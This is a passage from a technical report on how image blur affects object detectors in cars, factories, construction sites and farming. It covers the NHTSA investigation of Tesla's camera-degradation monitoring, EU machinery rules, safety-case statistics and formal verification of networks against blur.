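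The robot test used only about 200 labelled cars for each setting, and the researchers chose steady motion and little noise, which suited the method. The estimate took about 3 seconds on the robot's computer. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 42 metres in that time, and by then it may have finished the turn that caused the blur. Faster hardware would help, and a car could also predict motion blur from its speed and rate of turn, using the formula given earlier. Changing the exposure can't correct a lens that is out of focus. Wischow and colleagues suggest that a similar system could drive a focus motor, but with a fixed lens the only options are to drive more cautiously and have the camera repaired.

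### Tesla's degradation detection system

A US regulator is investigating what happens when Tesla's system for detecting degraded camera images reacts too late or not at all. The crashes happened in glare, fog and airborne dust, and the regulator doesn't attribute any of them in its documents to a slightly out-of-focus camera. The case is therefore evidence about monitoring and doesn't show that slight blur makes detectors fail.

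On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to recognize when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

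NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed this first stage, reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, which is when confidence scores are least useful as an alarm.

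On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In a second summary, NHTSA defines the suspected defect as the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The concern covers both Tesla's original version of the monitor and its later update. NHTSA also adds six recent incidents that may be related.

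Tesla started work on the update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The count of nine may be too low, because Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

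### What the regulator wants to know

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests, several of which could serve as a checklist for any degradation monitor. NHTSA asks for the monitor's cut-off points and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It asks how many training images showed fog, glare or dust, and which conditions the system can't recognize at all. It also asks how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction after it comes into view, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and how much time then remains before the system disengages.

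A correct alarm can still come too late. Suppose a driver at 100 km/h needs 2 seconds to look up and start braking, and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car needs 111 metres to stop, so the driver has to get the alert at least 4 seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle at 100 km/h.

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requests any tests of how this affected safety. A less intrusive alert may annoy drivers less when the alarm is false, but a driver who is looking away is more likely to miss it. The agency also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

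### Tesla's position

Tesla mainly argues that the driver remains responsible. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that FSD (Supervised) requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech* reports that, in a separate FSD investigation, the company has argued that it repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

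Tesla also defends the technology, saying on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of vision in glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk as saying that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier.

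The regulator objects that other public statements give the opposite impression. Its letter lists 15 examples, including Musk's reply to a post about fog, rain and direct sunlight, in which he claimed that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, had already asked Tesla in a 2025 email how such statements fitted with its owner's manuals, which require drivers to stay attentive. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

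Tesla's argument is strongest for fog and glare, which an attentive driver can usually see through the windshield, and much weaker for a fault inside the camera. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover. The system sometimes fails to detect it, and the driver can see it only by opening the camera's picture on the screen. Electrek gives no figures for how often this happens. A driver would be equally unable to see that a lens had drifted slightly out of focus, so the monitor would have to detect the fault without human help.

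The engineering analysis was still open in August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the individual crashes, the photon-counting tests and the driver alerts. The answers about cut-off points and false alarms were due on 12 August, although Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep them confidential. According to Electrek, NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case would mean by September 2027, and then either closes the case or seeks a recall.

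## Blur in factories, inspection and site monitoring

Cameras in factories, on building sites and in fields often run the same detectors as cars, but the consequences of a miss vary much more. When a camera is used to stop a machine if a person comes near, one miss can lead to an injury within a second, whereas a false alarm only interrupts production. A camera that checks for defects usually has one chance to inspect each part before the conveyor carries it away. A miss sends a faulty part to a customer, which matters far more for a brake disc than for a bottle cap. A camera that monitors a building site for missing helmets or people under a crane's load often has minutes of video in which to find the hazard. It can therefore miss the hazard in many frames and still detect it, but staying out of focus for months is unacceptable.

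For *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (2025), De Coninck, Gamba and colleagues interviewed a company that develops navigation for driverless warehouse trucks. The company cared more about detecting every nearby person than about avoiding false alarms, which only slow the truck down. It wanted reliable detection within about 6 to 8 metres and considered detection beyond that less important.

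### Where the blur comes from

Machines shake the brackets that hold their cameras, and twisting causes the most blur. The example camera from earlier sections has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. If its bracket rocks a tenth of a degree either way 25 times a second, a 10-millisecond exposure can produce a streak about 5 pixels long.

Fixed cameras may also stay in the same housing for years. Dust and oil settle on the housing's window, and heat and vibration can shift the lens, as they can in a car. Staff may not notice the blur, because a control room often shows many cameras at once in small tiles, and blur is harder to see in a smaller picture.

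Drones turn about three axes and move in three directions during an exposure. *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery* simulates all six movements and applies the resulting blur to colour and near-infrared pictures of crops. According to the paper, each picture usually comes from a different flight, so a collection of drone images contains many kinds of blur. A model trained on the blur from one flight may therefore perform poorly on images from the next.

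Unlike a conveyor camera, a drone can retake a picture. *Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV* (2026) describes a drone that uses a camera and a lidar to find insulators on a transmission tower, then chooses where to fly to photograph them. Crews now inspect insulators on foot with binoculars or by steering drones by hand. A drone that chooses its own viewpoints could also check each picture for blur and hover to retake any that are blurred.

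### A conveyor at 2 metres per second

Suppose a belt moves at 2 metres per second under a camera that exposes for 1 millisecond, and each pixel covers 0.2 millimetres of the belt. By the motion-blur formula given earlier,

blur length = 2,000 mm/s × 0.001 s / 0.2 mm per pixel = 10 pixels

A scratch 0.4 millimetres wide that lies across the belt would be 2 pixels wide in a sharp picture. In this example, motion blur spreads it along the direction of travel and reduces its contrast to a fifth of the original. A scratch that runs along the belt keeps its full contrast except near its ends. An engineer who tests the system only with lengthwise scratches could therefore approve a camera that misses crosswise ones.

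Shortening the exposure to 50 microseconds cuts the blur to half a pixel, but the sensor then collects only a twentieth of the light. The usual remedy is a strobe, a lamp that flashes only during the exposure. At ten parts a second, the strobe is on for just 0.05 percent of the time, so it can shine much more brightly without overheating than a lamp that stays on.

With a strobe, the shutter can stay open longer than the flash if little other light reaches the part. If the hall lighting is 1 percent as bright as the flash, it contributes a fifth as much light as the flash over a one-millisecond exposure. The picture then shows a sharp part with a faint 10-pixel smear over it. Closing the shutter after 100 microseconds reduces the hall's contribution to 2 percent, and a cover around the camera can reduce it further.

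A car can't use this method on pedestrians. Light spreads out with distance, so a lamp that lights a part from 50 centimetres away would need to be about 25,000 times as powerful to light a person equally well at 80 metres. The factory engineer also knows the speed and direction of the belt, and can choose the background. These advantages make some inspection problems much easier than road scenes, even when the defects are tiny.

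Brighter lighting reduces focus blur only indirectly, by allowing a narrower lens opening. The example camera covers 0.2 millimetres per pixel when it hangs 40 centimetres above its subject. If it is focused at that distance and the factory switches to a box 5 centimetres taller, each point on top of the box blurs into a disk about 2 pixels wide at f/2. Narrowing the lens opening to f/8 reduces the disk to about half a pixel but admits only a sixteenth of the light, so the engineer again needs a brighter strobe.

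### People near machines

Workers walk through a hall at varying distances from the camera and without the controlled light of an inspection station, but they are usually much closer to the camera than a pedestrian on a road. At 8 metres, a person spans 125 pixels in the example camera, ten times as many as at 80 metres. Even in a wide-angle camera with a quarter of the focal length, a person at 8 metres spans 31 pixels. A blur of 2 pixels should therefore do less harm in a warehouse than on a fast road.

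The truck also moves slowly enough to allow for some missed frames. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 1 m/s², it needs 3 metres to stop. If a person is 6 metres ahead, the truck has 3 metres to spare, which is 1.5 seconds of travel, or 15 frames at ten frames a second. If a worker steps out from behind a shelf 3 metres ahead, there are no spare frames.

Some measurements of how blur affects worker detection come from privacy research, in which researchers blurred people deliberately. De Coninck and colleagues collected 1,800 frames in a working warehouse and ran an ordinary YOLOv11 on them after blurring the whole picture. With blur strong enough to score about 8 out of 10 on a measure of anonymity, the detector's mAP was no higher than 0.2. With a filter the team had trained to hide identities while preserving what the detector needed, mAP was about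 0.6 at a similar level of anonymity. YOLOv11 also generated the labels, which people then checked, so the test may have overlooked workers that this detector tends to miss even in sharp frames.

*Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) used computer-generated video of building sites. Its system locates workers and a hanging load, estimates where the load could fall, and warns if a worker is inside that area. The researchers disguised the workers in several ways and compared the results with those from the unaltered video.

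| Measure | Blurred workers | Workers redrawn as cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Worker detections kept | 41.4% | 88.9% |
| Agreement with human labels of the hazard (F2) | 0.671 | 0.767 |

F2 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed hazards more than false alarms. The system kept a smaller share of its worker detections with blur than with any other disguise tested, probably because blur removed the outline and the limbs. It also kept only 77.2 percent of its detections of the load, which the researchers had left sharp, so blur in one part of a picture can evidently disturb detection in another.

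Blur affected the system's warnings less than its worker detections. More than half of the detections were lost, but the warnings still had an F2 score of 0.876 when measured against the system's own warnings on unaltered video. A system that monitors a hazard over many frames may need to detect the worker in only some of them.

Both studies used blur strong enough to hide a person's identity, so their results are of little use for predicting the effect of a lens that is 1 or 2 pixels out of focus. A safety engineer would need to measure that separately. Good results on stored images don't guarantee good results in the field either. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a network that classified camera images by whether a person was in an orchard vehicle's path. It seemed to work on test data but did less well in the field, though blur may not have been the cause.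 Mask R-CNN, which outlines each person, worked well in the same project.

### Helmets and scaffolding

Protective equipment is harder to detect than the person wearing it because it is smaller. At 50 metres, a helmet 28 centimetres wide spans about 11 pixels in the example camera, while a standing person is nearly 70 pixels tall. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which YOLOv3 detected several kinds of equipment with an mAP above 0.85. It also reports that newer YOLO versions consistently lose accuracy in changing light, when something hides part of a worker, and when workers stand close together. These conditions are separate from blur, but they occur on the same sites and leave detectors less able to tolerate it.

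The effect of blur also depends on how the designer defines an alarm. If the system first finds a person and then looks for a helmet, missing the helmet because of blur produces a false alarm about a worker who is wearing one. If the system looks directly for bare heads, the same blur can make it miss a worker without a helmet. Neither design raises an alarm if it misses the whole person. A sudden rise in helmet alarms could therefore be an early sign that a camera is going out of focus, but only with the first design.

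*Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) describes a construction site that its system missed because the camera was moving. The system reports a site only when it has detected enough typical objects. During a turn, motion blur made scaffolding poles hard to detect, and the traffic barricade and green divider that the system did detect were not enough to reach its threshold.

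The researchers propose measuring each frame's peak signal-to-noise ratio and discarding poor frames. Calculating this ratio requires a sharp copy of the same scene, so one of the single-frame measures described earlier would be more practical.

### Defects in products

Some newer inspection systems don't need training for each kind of defect. The user shows them an example picture with a box around the defect, and they search for similar defects. *UniSpector* (2026) tested how blurring the example picture affects such a system. Performance changed little up to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, and rose slightly at 0.5. It fell clearly beyond 2 pixels, about where the researchers found the blur noticeable by eye.

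This is one of the more reassuring results for slight blur, but its scope is narrow because the researchers blurred only the example pictures, not the pictures of the parts being inspected. In a factory, the opposite is more likely, since an engineer can choose a sharp example once, while the camera on the line takes new pictures all day.

Factories are also starting to use small vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these models with nearly 12,000 questions about 410 product photographs. They then repeated the questions after adding motion blur to a random half of the photographs and darkening the other half, because both problems occur on moving assembly lines. The best small models did better than the larger GPT-5 Nano but still fell short of what safety-critical inspection requires. A recurring weakness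 was that answers did not reflect what the picture showed when defects were subtle or the image was poor.

The wording of the question could also cause a miss in a clear picture. One model correctly reported frayed copper wires when asked whether a cable had any defects, but reported no major defects when asked to confirm that there were none. A factory that tests such a model for blur should therefore vary the questions as well as the pictures, or it may attribute an error to blur when the wording caused it.

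A network that restores images before inspection can smooth away defects and still score well on similarity to the originals, because defects cover so little of each image. *SafeRestore* (2026) describes a related study of 4,591 electron-microscope images with marked defects. Learned reconstruction produced the images most similar to the originals, but a detector found fewer defect pixels in them than in images enlarged by bicubic interpolation, a simple formula that blends neighbouring pixels.

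*SafeRestore* tested a more careful policy that chooses, for each image, whether to use the raw version, use the restored version or ask a person to review it. The policy met the required risk limits no more often than simple interpolation. These tests concern lost resolution more than lens blur, but they give a factory good reason to judge restoration by the defects found.

### Crops in the wind

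Wind shakes both plants and cameras, and Zhang and colleagues, whose modified YOLOv11 of January 2026 was described earlier, estimate that it can blur leaves by 5 to 15 pixels. They write that at 5 pixels a leaf's outline is still recognizable and a diseased spot is soft but detectable, while at 15 pixels the spot is almost impossible to detect.

The researchers photographed wheat in Xinjiang and added synthetic motion blur to the images. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for five of the detectors they compared.

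| Detector | Sharp set | Blurred set |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 71.2 | 62.8 |
| YOLOv11 with their changes | 79.4 | 88.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 68.7 | 43.3 |
| SSD | 55.9 | 77.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 54.1 | 73.2 |

Standard YOLOv11 lost 8.4 points, which moderate blur could plausibly cause, while two older detectors gained about 20 points. Blur is very unlikely to make pest damage easier to find, but the blurred copies tripled the size of the collection, so some detectors may have scored higher because they trained on more images.

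Other figures in the paper also conflict. The abstract gives the 10.4 percent lead mentioned earlier, but the table implies a lead of 26 points on blurred images. A list of results by class includes rice diseases, although the study is about wheat. The experiment is weak evidence for the size of the loss and not a reliable basis for a farmer to set a wind limit.

### Accidents and missing records

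None of these studies documents an accident that investigators traced to a blurred camera image. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imagined case in which a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognize the driver's colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

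The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that blur has caused no accidents. An investigator can identify blur only if the machine has saved its images, and an out-of-focus lens may look normal to someone inspecting the camera from outside.

### What machine-safety rules require when the image degrades

Older protective devices tend to fail safely when their optics get dirty. A light curtain, for example, sends beams across the entrance to a machine and stops the machine when anything blocks them, whether a hand or dirt. A camera with an object detector, by contrast, stops the machine only after it recognizes a person, so the machine keeps running if blur prevents recognition.

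Some camera devices avoid this problem by monitoring a known pattern and reacting when something hides part of it. Blur that wipes out the pattern would tend to stop the machine too. The IEC 61496 series of international standards, on protective equipment that senses people, covers such devices.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, sets a general requirement that protective devices "remain fully effective or give a stop command". If a component of the device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. The control system must also withstand the stresses and outside influences of its intended use, which in some plants would include dust and vibration.

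These clauses set no limit for sharpness. In practice, the manufacturer of a person-detecting camera must either show that the camera still detects people with the worst blur it is likely to develop, or build in a check that recognizes excessive blur and stops the machine. A camera that keeps delivering pictures but misses people is not fully effective.

The second option is easier with a fixed camera than in a car. The manufacturer can place printed test patterns within the camera's view and measure their sharpness every few seconds, so a blank wall can't be mistaken for blur. The patterns should be near the edges as well as in the centre, because a lens can lose focus unevenly. They won't show the motion blur of a running worker, which the manufacturer has to limit by keeping the exposure time short.

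The regulation also requires that users can test safety functions where applicable, and that they receive any special equipment and instructions needed for the tests. The instructions must state which inspections are needed for safety and how often. For a camera, that could mean cleaning the window every week and checking the focus with a test chart every few months.

The regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess. One is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this includes a detector whose weights stay fixed after training. Such a detector could still fall under a separate category for devices that detect people, which has its own assessment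 procedures.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It removes machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this makes the Machinery Regulation the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

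Many inspection cameras will stay outside these requirements. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety doesn't perform a safety function. A camera that sorts scratched bottle caps would therefore probably not count as performing one, although a camera that checks brake discs for cracks might.

Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that the change leaves workers without equivalent protection until the new requirements arrive. Manufacturers can meanwhile follow standards written for the AI Act, but standards can't create a duty that the law doesn't contain. Supporters argue that the change spares manufacturers from complying with two overlapping sets of rules.

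The gap is narrower than it may appear, because the AI Act's high-risk duties for other products also start only on 2 August 2028. For blur, the duty to stay effective or stop applies from January 2027 whether or not the device uses AI. Until the new requirements apply, there is no AI-specific duty on training data. Such a duty could lead an assessor to ask whether a detector has ever trained on images from a dirty or badly focused camera.

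## What a safety case must show about blur

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a car that brakes for pedestrians, the argument has to include a claim about blur that a test could prove false. The claim needs to state the kind of blur, its width in pixels, the size of the people in the image and the share of them that the detector may miss, because "the detector is robust to blur" is too vague to test.

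Someone has to choose those numbers. A group of researchers in Toronto and Waterloo has proposed basing them on human eyesight.

### If a person can see it

In 2022, Hu and colleagues proposed that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's decision either. A developer applies this rule in three steps.

The developer first chooses a change that could lead to an accident. The researchers started from a published checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision and kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. An out-of-focus camera is entry 1,018 on the checklist.

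The next step is to measure how much of this change people can tolerate. About 2,000 online participants saw photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers then sorted the altered images by

visual change = 1 − visual information fidelity

where visual information fidelity estimates how much of what a person could see in the original survives in the altered copy. A visual change of 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss. The human limit is the point at which people's accuracy drops by a statistically significant amount. For defocus the limit was 0.98, the highest of the eight changes tested, so people could still tell whether there was a car when almost all the measured visual information had gone.

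Finally, the developer tests the network on images blurred up to that limit. Its accuracy must be no lower than on the originals. Its answers must also stay the same, which the developer can check on unlabelled photographs. The human limit for this second requirement was 0.94 for defocus.

Six of the 13 image classifiers in the study were tested under defocus, and all six became less accurate, by 0.27 to 0.53 percentage points. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.61 to 99.21 percent, which roughly doubled its error rate, from 0.39 to 0.79 percent. The scores also count correct "not a car" answers, so the share of cars missed can rise by more than accuracy falls.

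None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but the test needed far more images for a pass or fail to mean much. Passing required a margin to allow for sampling error. In the paper's worked example, ResNet-50 scored 99.53 percent on original photographs and the margin for noisy ones was about 1 point, so it would have needed to score 100.5 percent on the noisy photographs to pass.

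The 2022 experiments didn't include an object detector. The group had tested one, YOLOv4, in a 2020 position paper, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues), but with noise instead of blur. After they added noise to a street photograph, the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original.

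That demonstration used one photograph, and it used software to estimate whether people could see the noise. The software rated noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about 66 brightness levels out of 255, which anyone would notice. The noise that confused YOLOv4 was much weaker, at about 8 levels, but the example is still a good reason to measure the limit of visibility with people, as the group did two years later.

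A larger study suggests that blur deserves special attention. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, compared classifiers with 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image damage, six of them blurs. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range from no visual change to total loss, and the gap was largest for blur. Vision transformers came closest. Fine-tuning on about 12,000 images also helped, raising ResNet-50's average accuracy over that range from 53 to 69 percent under median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours.

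In the study, people's accuracy fell in much the same way under five of the blurs, including Gaussian and defocus, so a developer could save money by measuring the human limit for one and reusing it for the other four. Motion blur would need its own experiment. The developer still needs to test the network on each blur separately, because changes that look alike to people can affect a network differently.

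### When the human limit is the wrong limit

A limit based on human performance can be too lenient. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, while a driver can often watch a pedestrian for several seconds, so the experiment probably understates what an attentive person can recognize. Drivers also hit people they failed to see, and a carmaker may want its system to do better than human drivers.

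The limit also depends on the pictures. For frost, it was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. For JPEG compression, it fell from 0.94 to 0.60. A pedestrian 80 metres away may be only 12 pixels wide, so the developer can't assume that the defocus limit of 0.98, which comes from photographs of cars, still applies. The developer would have to show people real road scenes and ask them to both find and recognize pedestrians.

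For other hazards, the limit can be too strict. A camera within its production tolerance may never produce a visual change close to 0.98. Training a detector for such extreme blur could reduce its accuracy on sharp images, as it did for Sayed and Brostow's networks for long exposures.

The most serious objection to the rule is that it allows the detector to miss any object that a person couldn't see in the image either. If a lens drifts so far out of focus that a distant pedestrian disappears from the image, the detector still meets the requirement, but the car could hit the pedestrian. The driver might see the pedestrian clearly through the windshield, because only the camera is out of focus.

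It therefore makes more sense for the developer to start by measuring how much blur the cameras produce across the production run, at the temperatures, speeds and exposure times the car will encounter, and after years of use. The detector has to work up to the level of blur at which a degradation monitor makes the car slow down or hand over control. Human performance is then a useful check. If a person easily finds a pedestrian in an image within this range of blur and the detector doesn't, the developer should find out why.

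### Comparing results before and after blurring

Once the requirement has numbers, the developer needs evidence that the detector meets it. Labelled images are expensive, but some tests can do without them. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output and checks whether it does, which doesn't require knowing the correct output.

*DeepTest* (2017) applied this to networks that steer a car. Blurring a road photograph shouldn't change the correct steering angle much, so a large change in the network's angle suggests an error. The altered images that broke this rule produced steering angles much further from the human driver's than the original images did. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) extended the idea to detectors by pasting an extra object into a photograph and checking whether the detector's results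 for the background stayed consistent. This exposed tens of thousands of errors in commercial detection services.

A tester could require that every pedestrian detected above the score threshold in the sharp image also be detected above it in the blurred copy, with an IoU of at least 0.5 between the two boxes. This rule suits defocus, but with motion blur the tester also has to allow for the shift in position described earlier.

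Suppose the detector reports 1,000 pedestrians in unlabelled sharp images and no longer reports 30 of them after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. An engineer can check whether those 30 people were far away, badly lit or close together. This test finds weaknesses without needing labels, so the tester can run it on all of the company's video.

But the result differs from a miss rate because, as in Pettersen and Zhu's tests, it excludes pedestrians the detector missed in the sharp image. Some of the 30 may have been false alarms that blur removed, in which case the test counts an improvement against the detector. A strict rule that nothing may change would also penalize YOLOv4 for finding the extra car in the noisy photograph. And a pass applies only to the blurs the tester tried.

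### What 3,000 tests without a miss can show

To support a claim about the miss rate, the developer needs labelled trials and some statistics. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which that chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

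With 3,000 trials and no misses, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses at most about 0.1 percent of pedestrians. A single miss raises the bound to 0.16 percent, and ten raise it to 0.57 percent. A bound of 0.01 percent needs about 30,000 trials without a miss.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, but misses often come in runs, as described earlier. If the 3,000 trials are 30 frames each of 100 pedestrians, and the detector tends to find or miss a person in all 30, there are only about 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 percent. Blurred copies of one photograph aren't independent trials either.

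The bound also holds only for the conditions in the test. Suppose a developer records 3,000 separate encounters with pedestrians on the road, the image is blurred in 1 percent of them, and the detector misses nobody. The bound is 0.1 percent for all encounters together, but 9.5 percent for the 30 with blurred images. The detector could be missing nearly one in ten pedestrians when the image is blurred without this test showing it.

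A developer who wants a bound of 0.1 percent for blurred images therefore needs about 3,000 independent blurred trials. If the safety case makes separate claims for four distances, five levels of blur, and day and night, the developer needs 120,000 trials to cover all 40 combinations. Artificial blur makes this many trials practical. The developer can also reuse the same people at different blur levels, as long as the trials within each combination are independent. If the trials use artificial blur, the safety case also has to show that it resembles the real camera's blur. A smaller test with a deliberately defocused camera could provide that evidence.

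A fair test also needs new images each time the developer retrains a detector that failed. If the developer retrains it until it passes on the same images, the calculation no longer holds, because the developer has chosen the network for its success on those images.

Even a valid upper bound of 0.1 percent on the miss rate may not be good enough. If 100,000 cars each had to brake for a pedestrian once a month, that rate would allow 100 missed pedestrians a month. Other parts of the car would catch some of these misses, but the safety case would need evidence of that too.

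### Proofs that cover every blur in a range

Testing can cover only a sample of possible blurs, whereas formal verification tries to prove that a network gives the right answer for every blur in a stated range. A program called a verifier starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer of the network. If every possible final output is correct, the proof is complete. If the ranges are too wide to tell, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each.

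Blur is awkward because it changes all the pixels at once. An older method let each pixel vary separately between the darkest and brightest values around it. That allows a huge number of images that no blur could produce, and the verifier proved nothing with it on the networks that Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, used for comparison. They instead described the blur with one number, z:

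image = (1 − z) × sharp image + z × fully blurred image

As z goes from 0 to 1, the image changes gradually from sharp to fully blurred, so the verifier has only one unknown to handle, however many pixels the image has. The table shows how many of 50 images the method proved safe for ResNet-18, a classifier with 11.7 million parameters. For each of the other images, it found a blur within the range that changed the classifier's answer.

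| Kernel width | Box blur, z up to 0.2 | Box blur, z up to 1 | Motion blur at 0°, z up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 46 | 32 | 42 |
| 5 pixels | 46 | 22 | 30 |
| 7 pixels | 46 | 14 | 24 |
| 9 pixels | 46 | 10 | 19 |

The images are from CIFAR-10, so a 9-pixel kernel is more than a quarter of their width. It's impressive that the method works on a network of this size. But mixing a sharp image with a blurred one only approximates what a lens does. A half-and-half mixture always keeps a good part of the fine detail, while a slightly defocused lens can erase some of it completely. A proof for every mixture therefore doesn't cover every focus error between perfect focus and the worst blur.

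Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), allow a much wider range of blurs by letting each number in the kernel vary separately, along with the noise in each pixel. With blur and noise together, they found images that fooled the network in 65 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the network, compared with at most 20 percent for noise-like changes alone. Networks that had looked safe under narrower proofs often failed this broader test.

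Some of these failures may never happen in a real camera. In one of the paper's example kernels, 11 numbers can each vary from 0 to 0.2, so their sum can range from 0 to 2.2. A real blur kernel adds up to 1, but this range includes kernels that turn the picture black or double its brightness. The verifier also looks for the worst possible noise, while a sensor's noise is random. A failed proof is a good reason to look more closely, but it isn't an estimate of how often the network will fail on the road. The paper describes verification for computer vision as "far from practical deployment".

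The example closest to a production tolerance is *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), which examined an airborne infrared wildfire detection system built by the defence company Elbit Systems. A distant new fire is smaller than one pixel, so its appearance depends mostly on the sensor's blur, which varies slightly from one unit to the next. The manufacturer supplied a function for this variation. The team asked whether the network's score would stay above its threshold for every permitted blur, fire position within the pixel and fire intensity in the required range.

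| Result | Background images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for every permitted blur | 548 | 27% |
| Counterexample found | 212 | 11% |
| No answer after four hours | 1,251 | 62% |

The paper's setup description lists 1,698 images for this test, but its results add up to 2,011. A successful proof took more than two hours on average, while finding a counterexample took 44 seconds. The network is also tiny, with about 92,000 parameters and an input of two 25-by-25-pixel frames. It only checks small crops picked out by another network, so a proof doesn't help if blur makes that first network miss the fire.

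The 212 counterexamples are still useful because they show that, against some backgrounds, blur that the factory accepts can make the system miss a fire of the intensity it should detect. The team traces these cases, which ordinary testing could easily have missed, to particular backgrounds and uses them to guide retraining.

Proofs for full object detectors are less developed. A detector outputs many boxes, and the verifier must handle their positions, overlap and the removal of duplicates. The detection task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used a cut-down YOLOv2 on images 52 pixels wide, with small changes to individual pixels and no blur. An input 640 pixels wide has about 150 times as many pixels. *VerifIoU* (2024) proved limits on how far a box around a runway could move, but left YOLO models and duplicate removal to future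 work.

Another option is to build a detector whose output can't change much when the image changes slightly. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, limited how strongly each layer of the network's classification part can react to a change in its input. Their detector held up better against deliberate attacks, but they don't prove that it will, and they note that certified defences for detectors are at an early stage. The attack in their opening example changes the image by a total of 2, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A mild blur, with an average difference of 4 brightness levels, changes a 300-by-300 colour image by about 8 on that scale. A guarantee up to 2 wouldn't cover that blur, although blur does less harm than an attack of the same size because it isn't aimed at the network's weaknesses.

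For now, a developer can reasonably try to prove that a small network making a narrow decision tolerates blur, but the safety case for a full pedestrian detector has to rest on tests.

### Which standards apply to a blurred camera

Several standards describe what carmakers' safety evidence should cover. None of those discussed here sets a blur limit for pedestrian detection, but they help identify what kind of problem blur is.

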